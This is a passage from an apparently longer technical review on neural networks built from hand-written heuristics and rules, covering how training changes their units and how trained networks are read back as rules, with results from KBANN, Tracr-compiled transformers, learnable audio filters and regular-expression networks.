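The data covered 106 proteins with 21,623 amino acids. Maclin and Shavlik divided the proteins at random ten times, each time training on two thirds and testing on the rest. The table gives the percentage of amino acids that each method classified correctly:

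| Method | All | Helix | Strand | Coil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chou-Fasman | 57.3 | 31.7 | 36.9 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary network | 61.8 | 43.6 | 18.6 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary network with its previous output | 61.7 | 39.2 | 24.2 | 86.0 |
| Chou-Fasman network after training | 63.4 | 45.9 | 35.1 | 81.9 |

The original method was a weak heuristic. Coil accounts for 54.5 per cent of the amino acids, so predicting coil every time would have been almost as accurate. Training raised the method's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, to 1.6 points above that of an ordinary network with the same number of hidden units. That lead was small but statistically significant, and it was also present with 10, 25, 50 and 85 training proteins. It was not very large with 10 proteins, although built-in knowledge might be expected to help most when data are scarce. Maclin and Shavlik suggest that so few proteins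 can be a misleading sample, since many proteins contain almost no strands and others almost no helices.

The two networks differed most clearly on strands. The ordinary network scored well overall by predicting coil very often, but it found only 18.6 per cent of the strand positions. The trained Chou-Fasman network found 35.1 per cent. The original method found slightly more, 36.9 per cent, so training did not keep every class at or above its starting performance on this measure. But the original method predicted strands far more often. The correlation between predicted and actual strands, which accounts for false alarms, rose from 0.23 to 0.33 with training.

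The ordinary network was at a disadvantage both because it started with random weights and because it lacked the connections that the Chou-Fasman rules supplied. Giving it its previous output did not help, so the lack of that input does not explain the 1.6-point difference, but other differences in architecture could explain some of it. Maclin and Shavlik did not measure how readable the trained network was, and they called extracting information in readable form "a basic problem" of the approach.

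### The same network with random weights

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, compared networks trained from a heuristic's weights with networks of the same architecture trained from random weights, which neither earlier study did. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. To get the heuristic's weights, they translated hand-written decision trees into networks with soft branches. For example, one simple rule for balancing a pole on a cart is to move left if the cart is to the right of the centre. When the cart is at position 2, the network version of this rule moves left with probability 0.88.

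The heuristic helped more in some tasks than in others. In pole balancing, the average total reward was 449,000 with the heuristic's weights and 401,000 with random ones. In a simulated moon landing, it was 86,000 compared with 55,000. In a small task from the strategy game StarCraft II, where units must find and defeat enemies, it was 8,900 compared with −1,300. Silva and Gombolay also tested a program that first imitated the heuristic and then trained on rewards. In the StarCraft task, it did about as well as the heuristic but no better.

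In the full game, the translated heuristic won 14.1 per cent of games against the weakest computer opponent before training and all of them afterwards. Against the "hard" opponent, its win rate rose from 10.7 to 26 per cent. The randomly initialised copy won no games after 5,000 attempts, even at the easiest setting. Silva and Gombolay undid any update that reduced the chance of winning, so the procedure itself helped keep performance from falling below its starting level.

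These results show that the initial weights can matter a great deal even when the architecture is the same, but they may not apply to ClusterNet. A random player of StarCraft almost never wins, so it has little to learn from, whereas a digit classifier receives the right answer for every training image. In the texture experiment of Zhang and colleagues, starting from the scattering transform helped when training data were very scarce. With 60,000 labelled digits, a randomly started ClusterNet might have done as well as one started from the heuristic.

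## What training does to the built-in algorithm

A network's answers can become right while its parts stop computing what the designer built them to compute. Two weights are enough to show this. A hidden unit multiplies the input x by v, and the output unit multiplies the result by u:

y = u(vx)

Both weights, u and v, start at 1, so the hidden unit equals x and the network outputs x. The target output in the training examples is 2x. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes each weight at a rate proportional to the error times the other weight, so u² − v² stays at its initial value of zero. The weights therefore remain equal, and training stops when uv = 2, with both at √2, or about 1.41. The output is now correct for every x, but the hidden unit equals about 1.41x instead of x.

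The weights u = 2 and v = 1 would have fitted the examples just as well and left the hidden unit unchanged, but gradient flow does not reach them. Suppose x is a distance in metres, and a fixed part of the network sounds an alarm when the hidden unit exceeds 5. After training, the alarm sounds at 3.5 metres instead of 5. If the training examples do not cover the alarm, the training error does not reflect the problem. Towell and Shavlik's method for turning a trained network back into rules also relies on units keeping their meanings. In this example, a reader who knows about the drift can correct for it by dividing the hidden unit's value by 1.41. In a unit with many inputs, training can also mix in quantities that the unit was not meant to contain, and rescaling cannot remove them.

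### The heuristic plus a correction

Let θ stand for all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values and f(x; θ) for the network's output. As long as the weights have not moved far,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

A linear approximation of the network's output around its starting weights has two terms. The first is the heuristic's answer. The second is a correction, which multiplies each weight's movement by how strongly the output responded to that weight at the start, and adds up the products. Every training run follows this approximation at first. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training "lazy" if it stays close to the approximation's path until the end. A lazily trained network is still the heuristic plus a correction. The alternative is feature learning, in which hidden units come to compute something new, so the approximation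 fails and the starting algorithm may no longer be there.

In the two-weight network, the output's initial slope with respect to each weight is x, so the approximation is x + x(u − 1) + x(v − 1), or (u + v − 1)x. At the trained weights this gives 1.83x, while the true output is 2x. The approximation misses 0.17x because both weights changed at once. If the target had been 1.1x, each weight would have ended at 1.049 and the approximation would be off by only 0.002x.

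For the squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a quantity that decides when training is certain to be lazy:

κ = initial error × curvature / slope²

The slope measures how strongly the output responds to the weights at the start, and the curvature measures how quickly that response changes as the weights move. Training is lazy if κ is far below 1, though it can also be lazy at larger values. In the two-weight network, the error is 1, the curvature is 1 and the squared slope is 1² + 1² = 2, so κ is 0.5. With the target 1.1x, the error is 0.1, so κ is 0.05.

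Other things being equal, a good heuristic is more likely to survive training than a poor one, because it starts with a smaller error. The scale of the starting weights also matters. Suppose both weights start at 10 and we subtract a fixed 99x from the output. The untrained network still outputs x, but the squared slope is now 200 and κ is 0.005. Training the network to output 2x moves the weights only to 10.05, so the hidden unit changes by half a per cent.

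A linear approximation can be exact even when the correction that training adds to the heuristic is large. The learned squared distance d² of Rajagopal and colleagues is linear in the entries of its matrix A, so the approximation is exact however much training changes them. Suppose training raises all 614,656 entries by 0.01. For two images that differ by 1 at every pixel, the heuristic's d² is 784 and the correction is 6,147, so the heuristic contributes about a ninth of the trained d².

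Lazy training can also be much less accurate. Chizat and colleagues forced two image networks into the lazy regime and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network's accuracy fell from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent and the other's from 91.0 to 56.7. Both did worse than a linear method with fixed features from the scattering transform, which reached 82.3 per cent. These networks started from random weights, so their initial slopes held little useful information, and lazy training that starts from a good heuristic might do better. But much of the accuracy of ordinary image networks evidently comes from units learning to compute new things, which a designer who wants units to keep their meanings hopes to avoid.

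### Which layer absorbs the change

The two-weight network outputs x whenever uv = 1, but the starting values of u and v determine which weight changes most during training. If u starts at 0.1 and v at 10, the hidden unit starts at 10x. Training the network to output 2x doubles u and moves v only to 10.0015, so the hidden unit hardly changes. If u starts at 10 and v at 0.1, the hidden unit doubles from 0.1x to 0.2x, even though this network computes the same function as the first one both before and after training.

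In both cases κ is 0.01 and the linear approximation is accurate to within 0.0002x. A network can therefore be lazy as a whole while one of its units doubles, so a designer has to examine a unit directly to know whether it has kept its meaning.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that have essentially this form, with a pair of multiplied weights for each input. The networks learn one task from small or large initial weights and then learn a second. Of all the solutions that fit the second task, training reaches the one with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty depends on what the network learned before. If the layers have equal initial scale and that scale is 0.01 in the paper's units, the penalty for a small coefficient on an input that mattered in the first task is about a fiftieth of the penalty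 on an input that didn't. At a scale of 10, the two penalties are nearly equal, and the first task has almost no influence on the second.

They also find that a smaller scale in the early layers lets a network reuse its old features while refining them, which helps when the new task needs some of the old task's features. The same settings affected accuracy in experiments with image networks and with small transformers doing modular arithmetic. All of these networks learned their features from data. A designer who writes the weights by hand can choose the scale more directly. If the units are linear or only turn negative numbers into zero, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 leaves the heuristic unchanged. KBANN's units don't allow this, since larger incoming weights make them steeper.

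### Audio filters that hardly move

Many speech programs first split sound into frequency bands with a bank of filters. The filters are usually spaced on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception and puts more filters at low frequencies. In a trainable version called LEAF, training can adjust each filter's centre frequency and bandwidth. A reader can still tell what a filter does from these two values, however much training changes them.

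In *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) started 40 such filters in four ways: on the mel scale, on the similar bark scale, at equal spacing ("linear") and at random frequencies. They trained each version to detect speech in noise and to identify 397 species of bird. They measured how much each filter changed by the Jensen-Shannon distance between its frequency responses before and after training, which is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They also trained versions in which the filters were frozen and only the rest of the network could learn.

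| Starting filters | Movement, speech | Movement, birds | Speech score (F1), frozen / trained | Bird accuracy (%), frozen / trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.841 / 0.862 | 71.6 / 73.4 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.826 / 0.858 | 71.4 / 71.8 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.834 / 0.860 | 70.8 / 71.6 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.802 / 0.807 | 68.1 / 71.5 |

In the speech task, the filters stayed close to where they started. They moved more in the bird task, but only the random bank visibly changed its overall shape, moving towards equal spacing. The distances exaggerate some movements, because even a small shift takes a narrow filter away from its old band. This accounts for much of the mel bank's distance of 0.13, because its low-frequency filters are narrow.

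The stability of the hand-designed filters does not show that they suit the task. If they had already been close to the best, the random filters should have moved towards them, but in the speech task the random filters stayed put and performed worst. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the training method fails to find good filters, and leave the cause open. The classifier behind the filters learns at the same time and may simply adapt to whatever filters it gets. The filters in this study are easy to read, but they kept their meanings at least partly because training did not improve them much.

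A poor start may matter less in other tasks. In sound labelling, *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) found that random starting filters worked "remarkably well", though not as well as mel filters.

### Compiled programs after fine-tuning

Audio filters are only the first step of a larger network. To study how training changes a complete algorithm, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know exactly. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used Tracr to compile two programs into small transformers. One counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and the other sorts the letters and returns the fifth-largest. They then fine-tuned the counter to count b and the sorter to return a letter of a different rank. Before fine-tuning, they added a little random noise to the weights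 because the many exact zeros in a compiled network made training unstable.

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each position in a string take in information from other positions. An attention map shows which letters the network draws on, so the researchers could check whether the counter still attended to the a's and whether the sorter still sorted. The table gives the accuracy on the new task after 10,000 training steps and what happened to the algorithm's original step.

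| Learning rate | Counting b (%) | Reading the a's | New rank (%) | Sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | distorted | 99.3 | distorted |
| 0.01 | 98.8 | kept, b's added | 52.6 | distorted |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | kept | 28.5 | distorted |
| 0.0001 | 28.7 | kept | 91.1 | kept |

The learning rate, which is the step size of gradient descent, affected whether the counter could recover its old skill after learning a new task. At a rate of 0.01, the network learned the new task and still contained the old one, and a little further training at 0.0001 made it count a's again. At 0.1, it learned the new task perfectly, but the same kind of retraining did not restore its ability to count a's.

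The sorter was more fragile. Training left the sorting intact only at the lowest rate, where it changed just the step that picks a letter from the sorted list. At the highest rate, training distorted the sorting step, but the network still reached 99.3 per cent test accuracy, presumably by some other method. The network trained at the lowest rate also scored well, but not as high, so a designer could not tell from test accuracy alone which of the two still sorts.

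Jain and colleagues also tried fine-tuning data with a shortcut, in which the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. The model could then get the number of b's by counting a's, as before, and adding a constant. At a learning rate of 0.01, it scored 98.3 per cent on strings with this pattern and 0.2 per cent on strings without it. After training on such data, removing a single weight could raise its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. The old computation was still there, masked by a small change at the end that the researchers call a "wrapper".

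Overall, they conclude that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". They found similar wrappers in networks that had learned their skills from data, including a small language model they had trained not to write stories with plot twists. For compiled programs, though, whether the conclusion holds depends on the learning rate and the program. Their definition of fine-tuning includes a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower than the one used in the original training, but a hand-written network has no original training to compare with. The counter did not learn to count b's at the two lower rates, so someone who wants to improve a heuristic as much as possible has a reason to choose a rate high enough to destroy it.

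*Tracr* (2023), the paper that introduced the compiler, warns that results in compiled models may not carry over to real ones, which are more complicated and less tidy. The warning applies less here because a translated heuristic is also a tidy, hand-built network. A bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from two short programs, which behaved differently.

### Circuits in fine-tuned language models

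Nobody designed the algorithms in large language models by hand, so researchers have to estimate the starting algorithm. They look for a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. After fine-tuning, they search for the circuit again and compare the results.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning changes circuits for arithmetic tasks that the models initially did badly, such as adding numbers and finding least common multiples. The components in the circuits mostly stayed the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much, mainly in the middle layers. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning only adds some components to an existing circuit, but Wang and colleagues point out that those studies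 used tasks the models could already do, in one case with about 98 per cent accuracy. This difference fits the formula for κ, in which a small initial error favours a small change. A component that still computes the same quantity after fine-tuning may pass it to different places, so someone who recognises the component can't assume that its role in the network is unchanged.

A more drastic kind of retraining turns a model that writes from left to right into one that fills in masked words in any order. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two such models with their originals. For each task, they took the 1,000 connections in each model that contributed most to the answer. In Countdown, a number puzzle that requires planning towards a target, one pair of original and retrained models shared only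 about 16 of these connections, and the other pair about 62. The computation also moved about 12 layers earlier. In a task that asks who received an object in a short story, the pairs shared about 320 and 160 connections, and the computation moved two or three layers later.

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly preserves the old pathways where the answer depends on the preceding text and reorganises them where it depends on the whole sequence. The change in depth supports this conclusion better than the shared connections do. Even in the story task, most of the 1,000 strongest connections were different after retraining, and one pair of models shared more connections in a gap-filling task, which depends on the whole sequence, than in the story task. The comparison covers only problems that both models solved, so it does not show what happened to the computation where retraining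 made the answers worse.

### Holding the structure in place

The simplest way to protect a unit is to freeze the weights that define it. If v is frozen at 1 in the two-weight network, training moves u to 2, the output is exactly right and the hidden unit still equals x. Freezing v does not reduce accuracy here because changing u is enough to correct the output. In the filter study, freezing lowered the speech score by 0.5 to 3.2 points (on a scale of 100) and bird accuracy by 0.4 to 3.4 points. The speech score fell least for the random filters, which training had barely improved. Freezing therefore lowers performance only slightly when the frozen part is already good or when training would not have improved it.

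Instead of fixing weights completely, a designer can add a penalty to the loss that grows as they move away from their starting values w⁰:

loss + (α/2) · ‖w − w⁰‖²

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) call this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. It replaces weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Weight decay makes sense when the weights start at random values around zero, but it weakens a built-in heuristic. For example, if it halves the weights and the threshold of the KBANN rule "A if B and C and not D", the unit's output for a case that satisfies the rule falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

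Li and colleagues tested the penalty on image networks trained first on a large collection of photographs and then on a smaller one. They measured accuracy on the new task and how much accuracy the networks lost on the old one.

| New task | New accuracy (%), weight decay | New accuracy (%), L2-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
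| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

The L2-SP penalty improved accuracy on every new task and greatly reduced forgetting. Li and colleagues also measured how well each unit's values before training predicted its values afterwards. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, units in the first layers scored close to 1 with L2-SP, and units in the deepest layers still scored around 0.6. With weight decay, even the first layers changed clearly, and the deepest units scored quite low. Freezing the early layers helped networks trained with weight decay, but even with the best choice of layers to freeze, they did not match L2-SP without any freezing.

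Keeping the networks near their starting point therefore helped here. But these networks started from features learned on very large collections of photographs, and the new tasks offered at most 100 training images per class. The advantage shrank with more data, from 2.0 points with 30 images per class to 1.1 with 60. The penalty suits a rough heuristic with plenty of training data less well, because it holds the network near a worse starting point when the examples could have improved it further. No one has run this experiment on the digit classifier of Rajagopal and colleagues, whose accuracy rose by almost 20 points when it was trained without such a penalty.

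A simplified calculation by Li and colleagues shows which weights the penalty protects. Near the best solution w*, let h be the curvature of the loss in some direction, which measures how fast the error grows as the weights leave w*. In that direction, the weights end at

(h · w* + α · w⁰) / (h + α)

The weights go 90 per cent of the way to w* if h is nine times α, but only 10 per cent if α is nine times h. The penalty therefore mainly preserves the parts of the heuristic that the examples barely constrain. Where a change would clearly fit the examples better, the weights still move, and the unit's meaning may change as a result.

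The penalty also pushes training towards the lazy regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved limits on how far the weights can travel, assuming a squared error and a network that is smooth near its starting point. Without the penalty, the limit grows in proportion to training time. With it, the limit levels off at a value inversely proportional to the penalty's strength. They also bound the gap between the trained network and its linear approximation. These results give a designer some reason, before training begins, to expect the trained network to be the heuristic plus a correction. But Rahimi Afzal and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty can hurt performance by confining the search to a very small region.

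The two-weight network shows a weakness of penalizing all weights alike. Suppose the loss is ½(uv − 2)² plus the penalty on both weights. With α = 0.1, both weights end at 1.40. The output is 1.97x, which is slightly wrong, and the hidden unit has drifted almost as far as it did without a penalty. With α = 1, both end at 1.32, so the output is only 1.75x and the hidden unit is still 32 per cent too large. If the penalty applies to v alone, the best solution is u = 2 and v = 1, which gives the right output and leaves the hidden unit unchanged. To choose the penalty this way, the designer has to know which weights give a unit its meaning. Someone who translated a heuristic by hand can list them, but finding them in a network that learned from data takes research.

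## Reading the trained network back as rules

If a unit still stands for the same thing after training, a person can read the rule it now follows from its new weights. Doing this for every unit turns the network back into rules. Towell and Shavlik tried this in 1993 on networks that KBANN had built from biologists' rules. Theirs is the most direct early test of whether a network that starts from a heuristic is still understandable after training. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) uses the term "neurosymbolic cycle" for this process of inserting rules into a network, training it on examples and extracting the corrected rules.

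### What extraction assumes

Rule extraction works on one unit at a time and assumes that every unit is nearly on or nearly off. A unit with an output of 0.5 is neither true nor false, so no if-then rule describes it. If all outputs are close to 0 or 1, each link carries either its full weight or nothing. Extracting a unit's rules then means finding the combinations of active links whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold.

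Extraction also relies on each unit keeping its meaning during training, because the unit's name comes from the original rules. If the unit for "binding region present" now responds to something else, the extracted rule has the right conditions but the wrong name, and every rule that builds on it by mentioning the binding region is misleading too.

Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that the units' meanings "usually are quite stable". They give no measurements, and they cite a 1986 paper by Sutton as a reason to doubt that this holds in general. They also say that meanings often shift when the task requires a concept that the original rules lack, because training adapts existing units to fill the gap. These shifts can be large, and they thought the system should at least flag the affected rules for review.

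### The M-of-N method

The obvious way to extract rules is to list every combination of inputs that switches a unit on. Suppose B, C and D have equal positive weights, E has a negative weight of the same size, and the unit switches on in four cases: B, C and D; B, C and not E; B, D and not E; or C, D and not E. One rule covers all four cases, "at least 3 of B, C, D and not E". Rules of this form, "at least M of these N conditions", are called M-of-N rules. They include "and" (M equals N) and "or" (M is 1), and they can be far shorter than a list. For example, "at least 5 of 13" replaces 1,287 separate rules.

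Listing every combination of inputs also takes too long, because the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Towell and Shavlik's method looks for groups of interchangeable inputs instead. Their example is a unit with seven inputs, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. If the unit's threshold is 11, the method's six steps work as follows.

1. The method groups links with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here it finds two groups.
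2. It gives every link in a group the group's average weight, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. It removes groups that make no difference. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two strong inputs give 12.2 without any help. The weak group therefore never matters. The method also switches off each group in turn while the network processes the training examples, and removes any group whose absence changes nothing.
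4. It freezes the weights, makes the units steeper and trains the thresholds again, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit switches on. This unit needs no adjustment.
5. It writes the unit as a weighted rule: the unit is on if 6.1 times the number of true strong inputs is more than 11.
6. It removes the numbers where it can, which leaves "at least 2 of these 3".

Removing the weights in the last step sometimes splits a rule into several. Suppose a unit switches on if 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Without the weights, this becomes three rules. The unit switches on if at least two of the first four inputs are true, if at least one of the first four and two of the last three are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the method keeps the weighted version.

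### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from biology. The promoter data had 53 promoters and 53 other stretches of DNA, each 57 letters long. The biologists' rules classified all 106 as non-promoters, so they were right half the time. The other problem concerned splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA before it makes a protein. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available sequences to save computing time. Each sequence contained one of two kinds of junction or neither, and the original rules classified 61 per cent correctly, largely by labelling sequences "neither".

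For each problem, they split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until they had tested on every part. They repeated this ten times. On new promoter sequences, the extracted rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks. The rules were significantly more accurate than every other rule-producing method in the comparison, including one that edits the biologists' rules directly. On splice junctions, accuracy did not differ significantly among the extracted rules, the networks and two decision-tree methods.

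The extracted rules for splice junctions did slightly better than the networks on new sequences. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. They had seen the same advantage earlier on promoters, but it disappeared when they changed the training to reduce overfitting.

The promoter network had about 3,000 links. A version of the listing method turned such networks into 322 rules with 1,582 conditions on average, and those rules were less accurate. For a network trained on all 106 sequences, Towell and Shavlik print a set of only nine M-of-N rules, compared with fourteen rules in the biologists' original set. The network had learned to ignore the original rules about the shape of the DNA. Since other learning methods also dropped these rules or seldom used them, Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the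 shape matters less than biologists had supposed.

One of the nine rules shows what a reader gets. The original rule recognised a binding region only if four particular places contained T, A, A and T. In the trained version, the region counts if this sum exceeds 10:

3.8 × (number of the four letters that match) + 3.0 × (G in the first place, C in the third) − 3.0 × (A in the first place, T in the third)

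Three matches give 11.4, so the region can now count with one wrong letter, depending on which letter it is. If the first place has an A instead of a T, the sum falls to 8.4 and the region no longer counts. If it has a G, the sum is 14.4, almost as high as the 15.2 for a perfect match. A biologist can check this rule by hand and ask why a G should be nearly as good as a T, which is hard to do with 3,000 links, though Towell and Shavlik admit that their rules are "somewhat murky".

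They judged comprehensibility by counting the rules and their conditions and by reading the rules. They counted M-of-N rules before the simplification step, which can increase the number of rules. In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), they had called the extracted rules "expert-comprehensible", but in the 1993 tests they did not ask biologists to explain the rules or use them to predict a network's answers.

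### Rules that leave out the mistakes

A small set of accurate rules is not necessarily a good description of the network. For that, the rules need high fidelity, which means that they give the same answers as the network, including its wrong ones. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples:

| Problem and method | All examples (%) | Network right (%) | Network wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
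| Promoters, M-of-N | 99 | 98 | 10 |
| Promoters, listing | 87 | 90 | 24 |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93 | 95 | 31 |
| Splice junctions, listing | 86 | 87 | 38 |

(One of the figures in the top row must be slightly off, since the overall rate cannot be higher than both of its parts.)

The M-of-N rules almost always agree with the network when it is right and seldom agree when it is wrong. A promoter question has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a wrong network are right, and they correct about nine in ten of its mistakes on these examples. That is good for accuracy, but someone who reads the rules to find out where the network fails will learn little, because the rules omit the weak links behind many of the failures. The low agreement rates are based on few cases, though. The splice-junction figures imply that the networks were wrong on only about 3 per cent of their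 training examples.

If the extracted rules often disagree with the network on the examples it gets wrong, that matters less to someone who plans to use the rules and discard the network. Towell and Shavlik present their method largely as a way to correct rules by passing them through a network. The disagreement does matter if the network stays in use and the rules are meant to explain it.

Other checks on extracted rules cannot replace a comparison with the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they allow at most one output for each input, but rules that pass both checks can still describe a different network. Similar accuracy does not show that the rules match the network either. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), small networks were 95.1 to 96.3 per cent accurate and the rules extracted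 from them 92.6 to 94 per cent, which the paper treats as a sign of high fidelity. But if a network is wrong on 3.7 per cent of examples and its rules on 6 per cent, the two could disagree on between 2.3 and 9.7 per cent of examples.

### Regular expressions as trainable networks

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, went through the same cycle with regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. One of their patterns recognises questions about distance:

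$* (how (far | long) | distance) $*

Here $ stands for any word, * for any number of repetitions and | for "or". The pattern matches every sentence that contains "how far", "how long" or "distance".

Every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads one word at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For this pattern, three states are enough: nothing found yet, "how" just read, and pattern found. The network keeps a list h with one number for each state and updates it with a matrix that belongs to the word it reads:

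new h = h · T[word]

An entry of T[word] is 1 if the word allows a move from one state to another and 0 otherwise. For the sentence "tell me how far", h starts at (1, 0, 0) and stays there for "tell me". The word "how" changes it to (1, 1, 0), because the pattern may have started with this word or may start later. The word "far" changes it to (1, 0, 1), and the 1 in the last place means that the sentence matches. Because h passes from each word to the next, this is a recurrent network whose weights are the entries of T.

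A separate matrix for every word would give the network too many weights, so Jiang and colleagues compress all the matrices into three smaller tables. They also add general-purpose word vectors, which help the trained network treat similar words alike. A final layer combines all the patterns' results into one answer. These changes make the untrained network differ slightly from the patterns. Training then adjusts most of the weights, although the table that links words to the patterns usually stays frozen.

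They tested the network on questions to an airline service, general questions, and text messages that might be spam. The table gives the percentage classified correctly. The ordinary network is a BiGRU, a common type of recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions.

| Classifier | Airline | General | Spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular expressions | 87.0 | 64.4 | 93.2 |
| Network before training | 86.5 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
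| Network, 1% of labels | 90.4 | 67.8 | 93.1 |
| Ordinary network, 1% of labels | 70.7 | 62.7 | 89.6 |
| Network, all labels | 96.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |
| Ordinary network, all labels | 96.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| Same network from random weights, all labels | 92.2 | 80.6 | 95.4 |
| Trained network converted back to patterns | 87.5 | 73.6 | 92.0 |

With 1% of the labels, about 40 airline questions, the network with built-in patterns led the ordinary network by almost 20 points. With all the labels, the ordinary network was just as good. But the heuristic network's architecture did clearly worse when it started from random weights, even with thousands of examples, so the heuristic's weights helped beyond the architecture. Some of that gap may have another cause, because if the word table stayed frozen in the random version too, training could not correct its random numbers.

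Jiang and colleagues turn the trained network back into patterns by multiplying the tables out to recover T, then setting every entry above a threshold to 1 and all others to 0. The converted patterns lose most of what training added, so they describe a much weaker classifier than the trained network. On general questions, the network had gained 26.9 points over the original handwritten patterns, and the converted patterns kept 9.2 of them. On airline questions they kept less than half a point out of 9.5, and on spam they did worse than the handwritten patterns.

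Towell and Shavlik lost almost no accuracy at this stage. One likely reason is that KBANN's units settle near 0 or 1, while nothing in the recurrent network pushes the entries of T towards those values. Towell and Shavlik also retrained the thresholds after simplifying the weights, and Jiang and colleagues do not mention doing anything similar.

The converted patterns are also harder to read than the originals. A pattern for questions about aircraft sensibly learned the words "jet" and "737", but it also contained a move that any of 787 different words could trigger. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is stricter than the original wildcard, which accepted every word. Still, few people would read a list that long. The researchers report only the accuracy of the converted patterns, not how often they agree with the network. A follow-up by Jiang, Jin and Tu (2021), *Neuralizing Regular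 Expressions for Slot Filling*, applied a similar translation to picking out specific information in a sentence. It again did best with few or no labels.

### Units and networks that start at random

In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) combined units built from rules with randomly initialized units in one network. The biologists' rules for splice junctions lacked some necessary concepts, so the researchers added hidden units with random weights near zero. Each added unit read a stretch of 20 DNA letters and fed a single output.

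After training, the units built from rules were almost always nearly on or off. The added units were less reliably so, and the researchers sometimes had to make them steeper in stages before they could extract rules. The added units also had no names, so each was named after the stretch of DNA it read. Some had learned the opposite of a useful feature and produced rules full of double negatives until the researchers reversed their signs. The resulting rules were still short, averaging fewer than six conditions. They were also fairly stable. In a typical set, 14 of 20 conditions appeared in at least seven of ten training runs.

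A few units that start at random can therefore become readable, at least in a network that relies mostly on built-in rules. Early attempts to extract rules from networks without built-in ones produced too many to read. Towell and Shavlik describe a 1988 study of a medical diagnosis network that found more than 400 rules for one of 23 outputs, even with a limit of four conditions per rule.

The M-of-N method depends on weights that fall into groups, which KBANN provides from the start. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, obtained such groups by training with soft weight-sharing, which draws weights into clusters. The extracted rules were more accurate on new examples than those of a standard decision-tree program, and Craven and Shavlik call them "reasonably comprehensible". The method can therefore extract rules from networks that did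 not start with any, although clustering the weights does not show what the hidden units stand for.

The same problem arises with recurrent networks. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extracts automata from ordinary recurrent networks. These networks lack the human-designed states that Jiang and colleagues' automata start with, so the method groups similar outputs and treats each group as a state. It then counts which words move the network from one state to another, but many words are too rare for this. About half of the 20,317 different words in one collection occur no more than twice, so the method has to guess most of their moves from those of similar states. Wei and colleagues also find the resulting tables hard to interpret, and instead explain the networks through the influence of individual words.

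No one seems to have trained the same architecture from both a heuristic and random weights, then compared how well people understand the rules extracted from each network. Jiang and colleagues trained both versions but report only accuracy for the one that started from random weights.

### Deep networks

A network with many layers makes extraction harder because small errors accumulate from layer to layer, and so does the length of the rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, avoided the accumulation by testing each layer separately, with the network itself supplying the correct inputs. For every unit they searched for the M-of-N rule with the lowest value of

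error + β × complexity

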